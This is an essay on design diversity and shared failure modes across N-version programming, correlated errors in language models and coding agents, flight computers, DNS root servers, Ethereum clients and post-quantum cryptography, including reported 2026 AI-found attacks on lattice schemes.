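A second product protects people from a flaw in the first only if it does not have the same flaw. In 2007, when many people wanted less reliance on Microsoft, the software engineer David Parnas warned in Communications of the ACM that supporters of diversity were assuming too much. He used two pumps as his example. Adding a pump of a different make improves reliability under four conditions:

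- *Redundancy*: one pump can do the whole job if the other stops.
- *Independence*: the failure of one pump doesn't make the other more likely to fail, and they share no resource that both need.
- *Deep diversity*: the pumps differ so fundamentally that they are unlikely to have the same design fault.
- *Interoperability*: the pumps work well together, since otherwise there may be more failures than before.

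Parnas thought that computer systems rarely met these conditions. When a Canadian tax system failed, nobody could submit a return, and a different operating system at Ireland's tax office would not have helped. Linux, the versions of Unix and Apple's system were also much alike, and their developers and Microsoft's had learned from one another. He added that programmers often overlook the same situations, so even programs that look different can fail on the same cases. Researchers had tested this last point twenty years earlier.

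### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions fail independently. They asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write versions of a program for an anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks them against 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven versions passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran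 each version on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already survived several million tests.

The students had written good programs. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 126 would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

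Some students had made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second version failed, so did the first. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then all involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

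Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the students' methods were casual and the testing inadequate. Their own study of six versions had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the study should have counted failures on the same input instead of identical faults, because these failures make a vote go wrong and quite different faults can cause them. The UCLA study had not measured this. A NASA group did, using 20 programs from four universities and a method much like UCLA's, and also found that the versions did not fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, was a member of that group.

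This seems to settle the matter in Knight and Leveson's favour, at least for small programs. But years later, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Vouk and another of the critics, Michael Lyu, still called fault correlation "a debatable topic".

Voting still made the system in Knight and Leveson's experiment about 17 times more reliable. Groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, against 700 for a single version. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one in a million, an improvement of over 600 times. The critics also argued that a vote gives a wrong answer only if versions make the same error, since otherwise there is no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has failed too. How much that matters depends on the job. Swedish State Railways turned the signals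 red when two programs disagreed, but a missile defence has no equivalent safe response.

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that nobody can show by experiment that versions fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare, as in the most demanding uses. To check that two versions fail together only once in a billion runs, engineers would need billions of runs.

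### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 why teams that never communicate can still fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, restates their model and applies it to AI. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a version by a randomly chosen team fails on a particular input. Two teams working apart then both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all the inputs that the program will meet, this becomes

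P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ)

Here *p*, the average of θ, is the failure rate of a typical version. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so the versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, that a typical version has a 10% chance of failing on each of them (θ = 0.1), and that no version fails on the rest. A typical version then fails on 1% of all inputs. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. Instead they fail together on 10% × 0.1², or 0.1%, which is ten times as often. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 10% chance of failing on it instead of 1%.

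A vote among three such versions would cut failures from 1% to 0.28%, compared with 0.03% if the versions failed independently. On some inputs, voting makes failure more likely. If 60% of teams would get an input wrong, a majority vote among three versions gets it wrong 65% of the time, and adding more versions raises that figure further.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods and so find different inputs hard. The covariance between the two kinds of difficulty then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose each method has trouble with 10% of inputs, as before, but the two sets don't overlap. Each version still fails on 1% of inputs, but the two never fail together, which is better than independence. If half the hard inputs are the same for both, they fail together five times as often as independent versions would. Keeping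 teams apart therefore isn't enough if they have learned the same methods. Parallel technology trees would protect against shared faults to the extent that they led people to find different things difficult.

### Operating systems and the parts they share

Miguel Garcia and colleagues searched 18 years of records in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws, for flaws shared by two or more of 11 operating systems. Several combinations of systems had few flaws in common, though systems from the same family shared many more. Parnas's complaint about shallow variety therefore applies to only some pairs of systems, and a careful buyer can choose a pair with few known flaws in common. The database contains only flaws that somebody has found and reported, so it may miss the most important ones.

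Programs on different operating systems can still share parts. Log4j, for example, is a free library that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 its developers repaired a flaw that let attackers take over a program by getting it to record a specially written line of text, such as a chat message in the game Minecraft. A great many companies' products contained Log4j, often inside another library, so firms had to search their systems to find out whether they had it. Running some servers on Windows and others on Linux gave a firm no protection, because Java programs run on both.

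The connection was even harder to see in the case of xz, a compression tool. Someone spent more than two years helping to maintain it, then hid code in it to give attackers a way in through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to most of the world's Linux servers. OpenSSH does not use xz, but some versions of Linux had adapted it to work with systemd, which manages background programs, and systemd's library loaded xz. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long and traced the delay to the hidden code. By then the code had reached mainly test releases.

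Finding hidden connections between two products therefore requires checking every part that each one loads, including the parts those parts load. The number of suppliers is a poor guide to independence, as American farmers found when crops grown from many brands of seed caught the same blight.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Companies often use one AI model to check another's work, or ask several models the same question and trust the answer they agree on. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that the models may agree only because they are all wrong in the same way.

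Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company.

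Comparing the models with random guessing overstates how unusual their agreement is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also agree on them. The link with accuracy may also be partly an artifact of mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the true answer, and this will count as a shared mistake. But these explanations can't account for the whole pattern. Two models from Google and Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

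When two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If they err independently and choose wrong answers at random, about 2% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If both are wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, about 9% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model marked another's answers. The marker gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

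The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was long a major obstacle to N-version programming, since several versions cost several times as much as one. Language models can now write dozens of versions cheaply, but those versions may have the same faults.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and had the remaining programs vote in groups. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of programs from a single model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language made little difference, and asking for unconventional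 solutions made almost none. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest sizes a problem allowed, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. Most of the twelve models were small or already old.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with newer AI models. The researchers gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are AI programs that write and correct code by themselves, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more.

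| | Knight and Leveson: students | Ron and colleagues: AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that never failed | 6 of 27 | 27 of 48 |
| Average failures of one version, per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of three versions voting, per million inputs | about 40 | 131 |

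A typical AI version was better than a typical student's, but three AI versions voting together were worse than three student versions. Voting cut the students' failures by a factor of about 17 and the AI versions' by a factor of three. Even the factor of three overstates the benefit of voting among AI versions, because more than half of their failures came from a single bad version, which the other two in a group could usually outvote.

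The agents' trouble came mostly from one shared mistake. Some conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group that included two of those versions failed on all 419, which accounts for nearly every failure left after voting. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in agents from several companies. Ron and colleagues still recommend the method because 68% of the groups of three never failed, which is reasonable when extra versions cost so little. But the gain would be larger if they could tell in advance which agents are prone to the same mistakes.

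Ghanem suggests a way to test whether an AI that writes code and another that checks it fail independently, which is to compare the share of deliberately planted faults that the checker misses with the share it misses of the writer's own faults. If it misses 10% of the planted faults and 30% of the writer's, the two have a common weakness, even if they come from different companies. Ghanem thinks that a different kind of tool, such as a program that proves properties of code mathematically, can restore independence for the faults it covers. But a proof cannot correct a wrong specification, and every version written from that specification will have the same fault.

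### When competing firms use the same algorithm

Sharing a system can do harm even when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each want to hire one person. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one from a supplier that gives every customer the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list. The paper proves that, under fairly natural conditions, each firm's best choice can be the shared ranking, yet if both choose it, they hire worse people on average than if both had used their own.

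Suppose there are three candidates, one worth 1 to a firm and two worth practically nothing. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a list 1.5 times less likely in a firm's own ranking and 1.6 times less likely in the shared ranking, so the shared ranking is a little more accurate. The chances of hiring the good candidate are as follows.

| Rankings used | First firm | Second firm | Either firm |
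|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 40.5% | 40.5% | 80.9% |
| Only the first firm uses the shared one | 42.1% | 39.8% | 81.9% |
| Both use the shared one | 40.3% | 40.3% | 80.6% |

The first firm gains by switching to the shared ranking, and the second then gains by switching too, but both end up slightly worse off than before either switched. If the shared list puts a good candidate last, neither firm will hire that person. With separate lists, the second firm assesses the candidate independently.

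The loss is small and occurs only under rather special conditions. In this example, the accuracy of the shared ranking must be between about 1.57 and 1.62. Below that range, the firms would not both adopt the shared ranking, and above it, they hire better people by sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples include one with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, with a loss of about 0.2%. In one standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk there.

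Raghavan has since defended monoculture against several of the usual objections. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) begin with the most common one, that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it ranks low will never find work. They reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If 100 people apply to 90 firms with one job each, ten will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm leaves out the ten people it ranks lowest. With 90 different algorithms, someone whom every firm ranks second could get no job if each firm ranks a different person first.

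Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation appears to show the opposite. In it, 20 firms each interview their top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If each firm chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, and if all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. But 20 perfect recruiters would also all choose the same quarter and reject the other 75%. The simulation therefore measures how much the models agree, and some of that agreement may be correct.

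Hedden and Raghavan's reply is strongest where the number of places is fixed. It is weaker for medical diagnosis, because one patient's correct diagnosis does not prevent another's. A patient who asks for a second opinion gains little if both doctors rely on the same model.

They take more seriously the objection that many separate algorithms together hold more information than one. They answer that a supplier could combine all the algorithms into one, for instance by averaging their scores, and let every firm use it. The combined algorithm could do as well as the separate ones or better, but they doubt whether it is practical, and rival firms would have to hand over their methods. A fault in it would also reach every firm at once, which is the kind of risk CrowdStrike's customers faced.

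Firms may not be able to obtain different algorithms if they all have to learn from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that do not all fail on the same person. The answer depends on whether a mistake comes from an unlucky random choice during training, which training again with new random choices can correct. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for methods that nearly always produce the same model from different samples when the random choices stay the same. With such a method, the sample has little influence on the mistakes, so each new set of random choices gives another chance to avoid them.

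Retraining does not help when the data is at fault. Suppose that one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to some unusual group. A dataset of 1,000 people will contain nobody from that group 37% of the time, and every model trained on it may reject all of the group's members. With 5,000 people, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. Ghanem notes that competing companies usually train language models on much of the same public text, so these models have the same problem on a larger scale. Buying from several companies therefore gives little protection on subjects that the text leaves out, and a separate ecosystem would give more only if its developers collected their own data.

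## Where has diversity been built in on purpose, and did it help?

Some engineers use several different designs for the same job so that one flaw will not stop everything. Airliner makers do this, as do the operators of the internet's domain name system, Ethereum developers and the agencies that choose cryptographic standards. Failures in all four fields have since shown how much protection this gives.

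### Flight computers at Airbus and Boeing

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's movements into movements of surfaces on the wings and tail. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has five of these computers, of two kinds. Thomson-CSF built two around a Motorola processor, and SFENA and Aérospatiale built three around an Intel processor. Each computer has one channel that calculates commands and another that checks them, and the two channels run different software. The aircraft therefore carries four programs, although one could do the work. Airbus paid to write and certify all four, and airlines pay to stock spare parts for both kinds of computer.

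The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three main flight computers, each containing an Intel, a Motorola and an AMD processor. All nine processors run the same program, which three different compilers translate. Boeing had intended to have separate teams write separate versions, but gave up the plan because the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were losing their independence. The 777 has protection against a fault in a chip or a compiler, but a mistake in the program itself would reach all nine processors.

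Neither arrangement protected passengers from bad sensor data. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth dived twice without any command from its pilots, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers. One of the aircraft's three sensor units had sent false spikes in its readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight computers responded to a spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but another spike that arrived just as that time ended got through. Australian investigators traced the problem to this rule, so the checking channel was no better able to spot the false reading. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines 777 climbing away from Perth pitched up sharply, although its flight computers were working correctly, because its main sensor unit had started using an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier.

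Each aircraft contains different kinds of computer, but the aircraft are like one another, so a fault in one kind can affect many of them at once. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún pitched down without warning and diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital. Airbus suspected that intense solar radiation had corrupted data in one of the Thomson-CSF computers, whose software had recently been updated. In late November it told airlines to act on about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. Most needed only the previous version of the software, which took a few hours to reinstall, and by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

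### The servers at the root of the internet

When a computer looks up a name such as example.org and doesn't yet know where to ask, it starts with a root server, which directs it to the servers for .org. There are 13 root server addresses, run by twelve organisations, including NASA, the University of Maryland and Verisign, from well over a thousand sites. For years almost all the root servers used a program called BIND. In 2003 RIPE NCC, which runs one of the 13 from Amsterdam, moved to NSD, a program that the Dutch laboratory NLnet Labs had written from scratch. Some other operators now use NSD, the Czech program Knot or their own software.

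A flaw disclosed in July 2015 let a single malformed message crash any BIND server. Operators who used BIND had to patch it in a hurry, but the flaw did not affect servers running NSD, and the root kept answering. A failure in May 2024 tested the use of separate organisations more than the use of separate programs. For about four days, a routing change kept the server run by Cogent, an American network company, from receiving updates to the root's list of domains, and also silenced the alarms. The other 12 addresses had the current list and no lookups went unanswered, though engineers postponed a planned security change to .gov.

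All 13 addresses publish the same list, so a mistake in it would reach all of them, whatever program they ran. The programs also follow the same rules. In February 2024 German researchers published KeyTrap, an attack on the servers that look up names for users and check the digital signatures on the answers. The standard required these servers to try every combination of keys and signatures, so one crafted answer could keep a server busy for up to 16 hours. BIND and its main rivals were all vulnerable because they followed the standard.

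### Ethereum's several programs

Ethereum is a public ledger that records payments in its own currency, ether. Computers called validators, each backed by a deposit of at least 32 ether, vote on each new block of transactions. A block becomes final once validators holding two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. Each validator needs two programs, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that handles the votes. Several teams write competing versions of both from a common specification, with money from the Ethereum Foundation and from companies such as Consensys.

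Suppose one of these programs has a fault and accepts an invalid block. The damage depends on how many validators use it.

| Share of deposits behind the faulty program | Result |
|---|---|
| Under one third | The rest still reach two thirds and carry on. The faulty validators miss some income until they update. |
| Between one and two thirds | Neither side reaches two thirds, so nothing becomes final until somebody repairs the program. |
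| Over two thirds | The invalid block becomes final. |

Once an invalid block has become final, repairing the program is not enough to rescue the validators that voted for it. They can't just rejoin the correct chain, because the network penalizes validators that vote for two conflicting histories. But on the correct chain they count as absent, and when blocks stop becoming final, Ethereum gradually reduces the deposits of absent validators. After *t* voting rounds of 6.4 minutes, a fraction exp(−*t*²/2²⁵) of the deposit is left. The loss is about 7% after one week and nearly half after three, when the network expels an ordinary validator. The alternative is for the whole community to accept the invalid block, which might have created ether out of nothing.

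On 11 and 12 May 2023, blocks on Ethereum's main network stopped becoming final, first for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour, because processing old votes had overloaded two consensus clients, Prysm and Teku. Two later client failures belong in the harmless row of the table. On 21 January 2024, a bug in the execution client Nethermind stopped about 8% of validators, but blocks continued to become final and the developers released a fix within hours. About four fifths of validators then used another client, Geth, and a similar bug there would have stopped the network from finalising blocks. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that had run only Geth, soon began moving some of its validators to other clients.

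Ethereum came closer to losing finality on 4 December 2025. Hours after an upgrade, the consensus client Prysm became overloaded recalculating old data, and participation in the votes fell to 75%, when two thirds is required for blocks to become final. Validators left 248 of 1,344 block slots empty and lost about 382 ether in rewards. Roughly half of all validators were using another consensus client, Lighthouse, and if it had failed in the same way, blocks would have stopped becoming final.

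Separate programs did not help on Holesky, a test network for developers, because the failure came from a wrong setting rather than from any team's code. When the network was upgraded in February 2025, the developers of three execution clients, including Geth and Nethermind, had all set the wrong address for the contract that receives deposits. Well over two thirds of validators ran these clients and voted for an invalid block that correctly configured clients rejected. Holesky took two weeks to recover.

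### How NIST spread its bets

Nearly all secure internet connections use RSA or elliptic curves, and a single quantum algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 would break both. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to run it on real keys, but an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later if one is built. In December 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, invited cryptographers to propose replacements, and accepted 69 entries for the first round. Most were based on five branches of mathematics.

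| Branch | What an attacker has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lattices | Solve a large set of equations whose answers contain small errors | ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM |
| Error-correcting codes | Remove deliberate errors from a scrambled message | HQC, Classic McEliece, BIKE |
| Hash functions | Find an input that produces a given output | SLH-DSA |
| Quadratic equations | Solve many equations in many unknowns at once | Rainbow |
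| Isogenies | Find a hidden route between two elliptic curves | SIKE |

In a small version of the lattice problem, two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, are secret, but it is public that 3*x* + 5*y* is about 28, 7*x* + 2*y* is about 33 and 2*x* + 9*y* is about 35, where each total may be off by one. A little trial and error gives *x* = 4 and *y* = 3. ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, has between 512 and 1,024 unknowns, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

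Researchers broke two of the branches on ordinary computers while NIST was still choosing. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM, showed how to recover a Rainbow key in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow was 17 years old and one of NIST's three remaining finalists for digital signatures. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study, and by the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a 1997 theorem that specialists in isogenies had not connected with SIKE.

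The breadth of the competition helped here, because NIST could drop both candidates and still have others. But three of the four methods it selected in July 2022 used lattices, including ML-KEM, the only one for agreeing on keys. NIST's *Fourth Round Status Report* (2025) describes the search for a second key-agreement method. The remaining candidates were BIKE, Classic McEliece and HQC, all based on error-correcting codes. NIST chose HQC on 11 March 2025, and its announcement described HQC as a backup, based on different mathematics, in case someone found a weakness in ML-KEM. HQC sends roughly four times as much data as ML-KEM to set up a connection, so it was a poor choice for everyday use, though reasonable as a backup.

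Signatures already had a backup in SLH-DSA, a standard since August 2024 that depends only on hash functions. Its signatures take 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for the lattice-based ML-DSA, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). Taxpayers and universities pay for most of the design and checking of such backups, and using one slows connections and takes more memory.

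### Hybrid encryption

A backup algorithm that is not yet in use cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Hybrid encryption therefore uses two methods from the start. The two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and on another with ML-KEM, then feed both into a hash function to make the key. An attacker who finds only one of the secrets learns nothing useful about the key. With hybrid signatures, the recipient accepts a message only if two different signatures are both valid.

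In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a version of SIKE on live browser connections, combined with an elliptic-curve method called X25519. Castryck and Decru later broke that version in an hour. Anyone who had recorded the traffic could now break the SIKE half, but would still need a quantum computer to break X25519.

Combining ML-KEM with the elliptic-curve method X25519 adds less than 3% to the data that ML-KEM sends. *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), from Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI, treats such hybrids as a central measure until 2035. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Developments in PQC* lists them as mandatory in EU and German recommendations for agreeing on keys, but not in American or British ones. One reason for leaving them out is that two methods need more code, and more code has more mistakes.

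A hybrid protects only against attacks that leave at least one of its halves unbroken. The table shows which combinations would protect a message under three attacks.

| Method | Ordinary computer breaks ML-KEM | Quantum computer breaks elliptic curves only | Quantum computer breaks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve alone | safe | broken | broken |
| ML-KEM alone | broken | safe | broken |
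| Elliptic curve and ML-KEM | safe | safe | broken |
| ML-KEM and HQC | safe | safe | safe |

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack of the kind listed in the table's last column. Its unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems close to those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the algorithm weakens the mathematics only slightly and that Anthropic saw no real-world risk.

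The attack exploits a shortcut that makes ML-KEM efficient. ML-KEM arranges the coefficients of its equations in blocks of 256 by 256, and the first row of each block determines all the others. Cryptographers call such lattices structured. FrodoKEM uses unstructured lattices, so its public key is larger, at 15,632 bytes compared with 1,184 for ML-KEM at a similar level of security.

Before the announcement, Anthropic showed the results to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack takes *n*^O(log *n*) steps for a fixed number of blocks, where *n* is the block size. Cryptographers had expected the number of steps to grow much faster with *n*. As a rough illustration that ignores constants, when *n* goes from 256 to 1,024, 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴,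 but *n*^(log₂ *n*) rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰.

The attack is useless for now because its constants are so large. CIRG estimated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer and are still out of reach. ML-KEM also gets stronger by adding blocks while *n* stays at 256, so the attack's slower growth in *n* does not apply directly. But CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future, and nobody knows whether the improvements will ever reduce the number of operations needed at real key sizes.

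Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. It also found no better attack on structured or unstructured lattices using ordinary computers. CIRG mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. An elliptic-curve hybrid would help against those attacks but not against Anthropic's, because a quantum computer big enough to run Anthropic's attack could already break the elliptic curve.

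CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer would break existing methods. It also encouraged hybrids with two different mathematical foundations and asked NIST to standardise more designs "even at some cost in efficiency". Its support for more variety is more persuasive because some of its members had reason to defend lattices. Vadim Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert, both listed as members, wrote a 2012 paper with Oded Regev that claimed very strong guarantees for structured lattices. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had attacked that paper in June on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), arguing that ideal lattices, the simplest structured kind, were already too damaged to rely on. Bernstein was not neutral either, since he helped design some of the competing methods.

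On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. They saw no immediate, widespread threat but did not identify the methods affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises this omission. NIST (2026) responded the next day that it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It urged organisations to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, and cryptographers to revisit their projections in view of how fast AI is improving. Because system owners don't know which methods are weak, they have good reason to use two together.

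NIST had recognised the danger of relying on lattices 20 months before Anthropic's announcement, but HQC was not ready. In March 2025 NIST expected a draft within about a year and a final version in about two. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which lists announcements up to 27 October 2026, contains no draft of HQC. Bureaucracy Times reports that NIST has no current plans for any other backup for agreeing on keys. The NSA has gone further towards a monoculture. Its rules for national security systems specify ML-KEM and ML-DSA, both based on structured lattices. They allow hash-based signatures only for software and firmware, and exclude SLH-DSA altogether.

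### Other methods that weakened in 2026

Germany had kept more backups in reserve than the United States, and one of them failed. Classic McEliece, a code-based scheme, is based on a 1978 design, and BSI had endorsed it repeatedly since 2020. Its public keys are very large, at least a quarter of a megabyte, but many people considered it the safest choice. The Quantum Insider's *ISO Standardizes Classic McEliece for Quantum-Resistant Encryption* (2026) reported in mid-July that the scheme had become an international standard.

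On 10 August Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun published a much faster way to tell a McEliece public key from random data, along with a decryption attack that depends on unproven assumptions, according to the security company Keyfactor. *Classic McEliece* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that by October Germany's BSI was advising against new deployments of the scheme, although no practical attack existed. German users still had ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, but a country whose only backup was Classic McEliece would have had no backup left.

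HQC also uses codes but does not rely on disguising one code as another, so this line of attack should not carry over directly. Like ML-KEM, it keeps its keys small with a repeating pattern. Nobody has shown that this makes HQC vulnerable to anything like Anthropic's attack, but HQC and ML-KEM have more in common than their different branches suggest.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack by Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a lattice-based signature candidate. The model developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it cut the estimated work needed to recover a key from the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK's designers had known of the attack since June and withdrew the scheme 17 hours after it became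 public. The attack did not extend to other lattice schemes.

In the second half of 2026, cryptographers weakened a structured lattice scheme, a code-based scheme and the theory behind the main standards, all within about four months. Schemes based on different branches of mathematics fail for different reasons, but they can fail at about the same time if cryptographers use the same powerful tools to search all of them for weaknesses. Standards agencies may now need three or four candidates to keep two working methods.

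Cryptographic constructions can also fail outside their underlying mathematics. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find faults in eight published constructions, and every fault lay one level above the hard problem that the construction relied on. In one voting protocol, for example, a person under pressure could no longer hide how they had voted. A method from another branch may contain this kind of mistake too, so using two methods together helps unless both contain one.

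### China's own algorithms

China already has national encryption standards, including SM2 for public keys and SM4 for data. SM2 uses an elliptic curve, so a quantum computer that could break Western elliptic-curve methods would break it too. Chinese cryptographers held a competition for replacements that ended in January 2020, and the public-key schemes that won first prizes, LAC and two from the Aigis family, all used structured lattices. South Korea ran its own competition and in January 2025 chose four methods, three of which use lattices. In both countries, researchers who read the same papers again converged on similar methods.

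In February 2025 China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards began a larger programme, inviting proposals from anywhere in the world for new public-key methods, hash functions and ciphers. It started with draft rules for the public-key entries and took comments on them until mid-March. NIST had issued its own call more than eight years earlier and took nearly eight years to publish its first standards. At that pace, China would reach the same point in about 2032, though it can learn from NIST's published analyses and may be much quicker.

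The programme would add most to the world's security by choosing something NIST hasn't. One Chinese proposal, Scloud+, uses unstructured lattices and tries to make them more efficient. Its designers include Xiaoyun Wang, famous for attacks on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. After the results of November 2026, a widely used standard based on unstructured lattices would be a useful alternative to ML-KEM, for China and other countries. A Chinese version of ML-KEM with different parameters would free China from American standards, but a better attack on structured lattices would affect both versions. Other governments face the same choice, and GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists Malaysia as developing its own algorithms.

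### Conditions that the successful cases share

Diversity has worked best where a common specification lets one design take over from another. A computer can look up a web address in the same way whether the root server runs BIND or NSD. But everybody who follows a specification inherits its mistakes, as KeyTrap, the Qantas flight and the wrong address on Holesky showed. The specification therefore has to set few rules for how each team does its work, and people have to check it more carefully than any single program.

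Separate teams help most when they also use different methods, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty would predict. Airbus gave its two kinds of flight computer different functions as well as different builders, while Boeing concluded that separate teams working from the same requirements would cost more than they were worth. The national cryptography competitions had separate judges, but most of the winners used lattices.

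The alternative also has to be running, or at least ready, before the failure. All the root servers answer queries every day, and airlines could reinstall the A320's earlier software in hours because it had already flown. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) applies the same idea to cryptography, defining crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. HQC is not ready yet, because organisations cannot practise moving to it until the standard exists.

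Finally, people need a reason to choose the less popular design. An Ethereum validator that uses a minority client loses less if the client fails, because penalties grow when many validators fail together. Validator owners therefore bear part of the shared risk, which buyers of Windows or CrowdStrike never did. Airbus had to convince safety regulators, and the DNS root operators are few enough to know what the others are running. Ordinary buyers of post-quantum cryptography have no similar incentive, so unless governments require a second method, most organisations will probably install only ML-KEM.

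## How many parallel lines are worth having, and how much contact between them?

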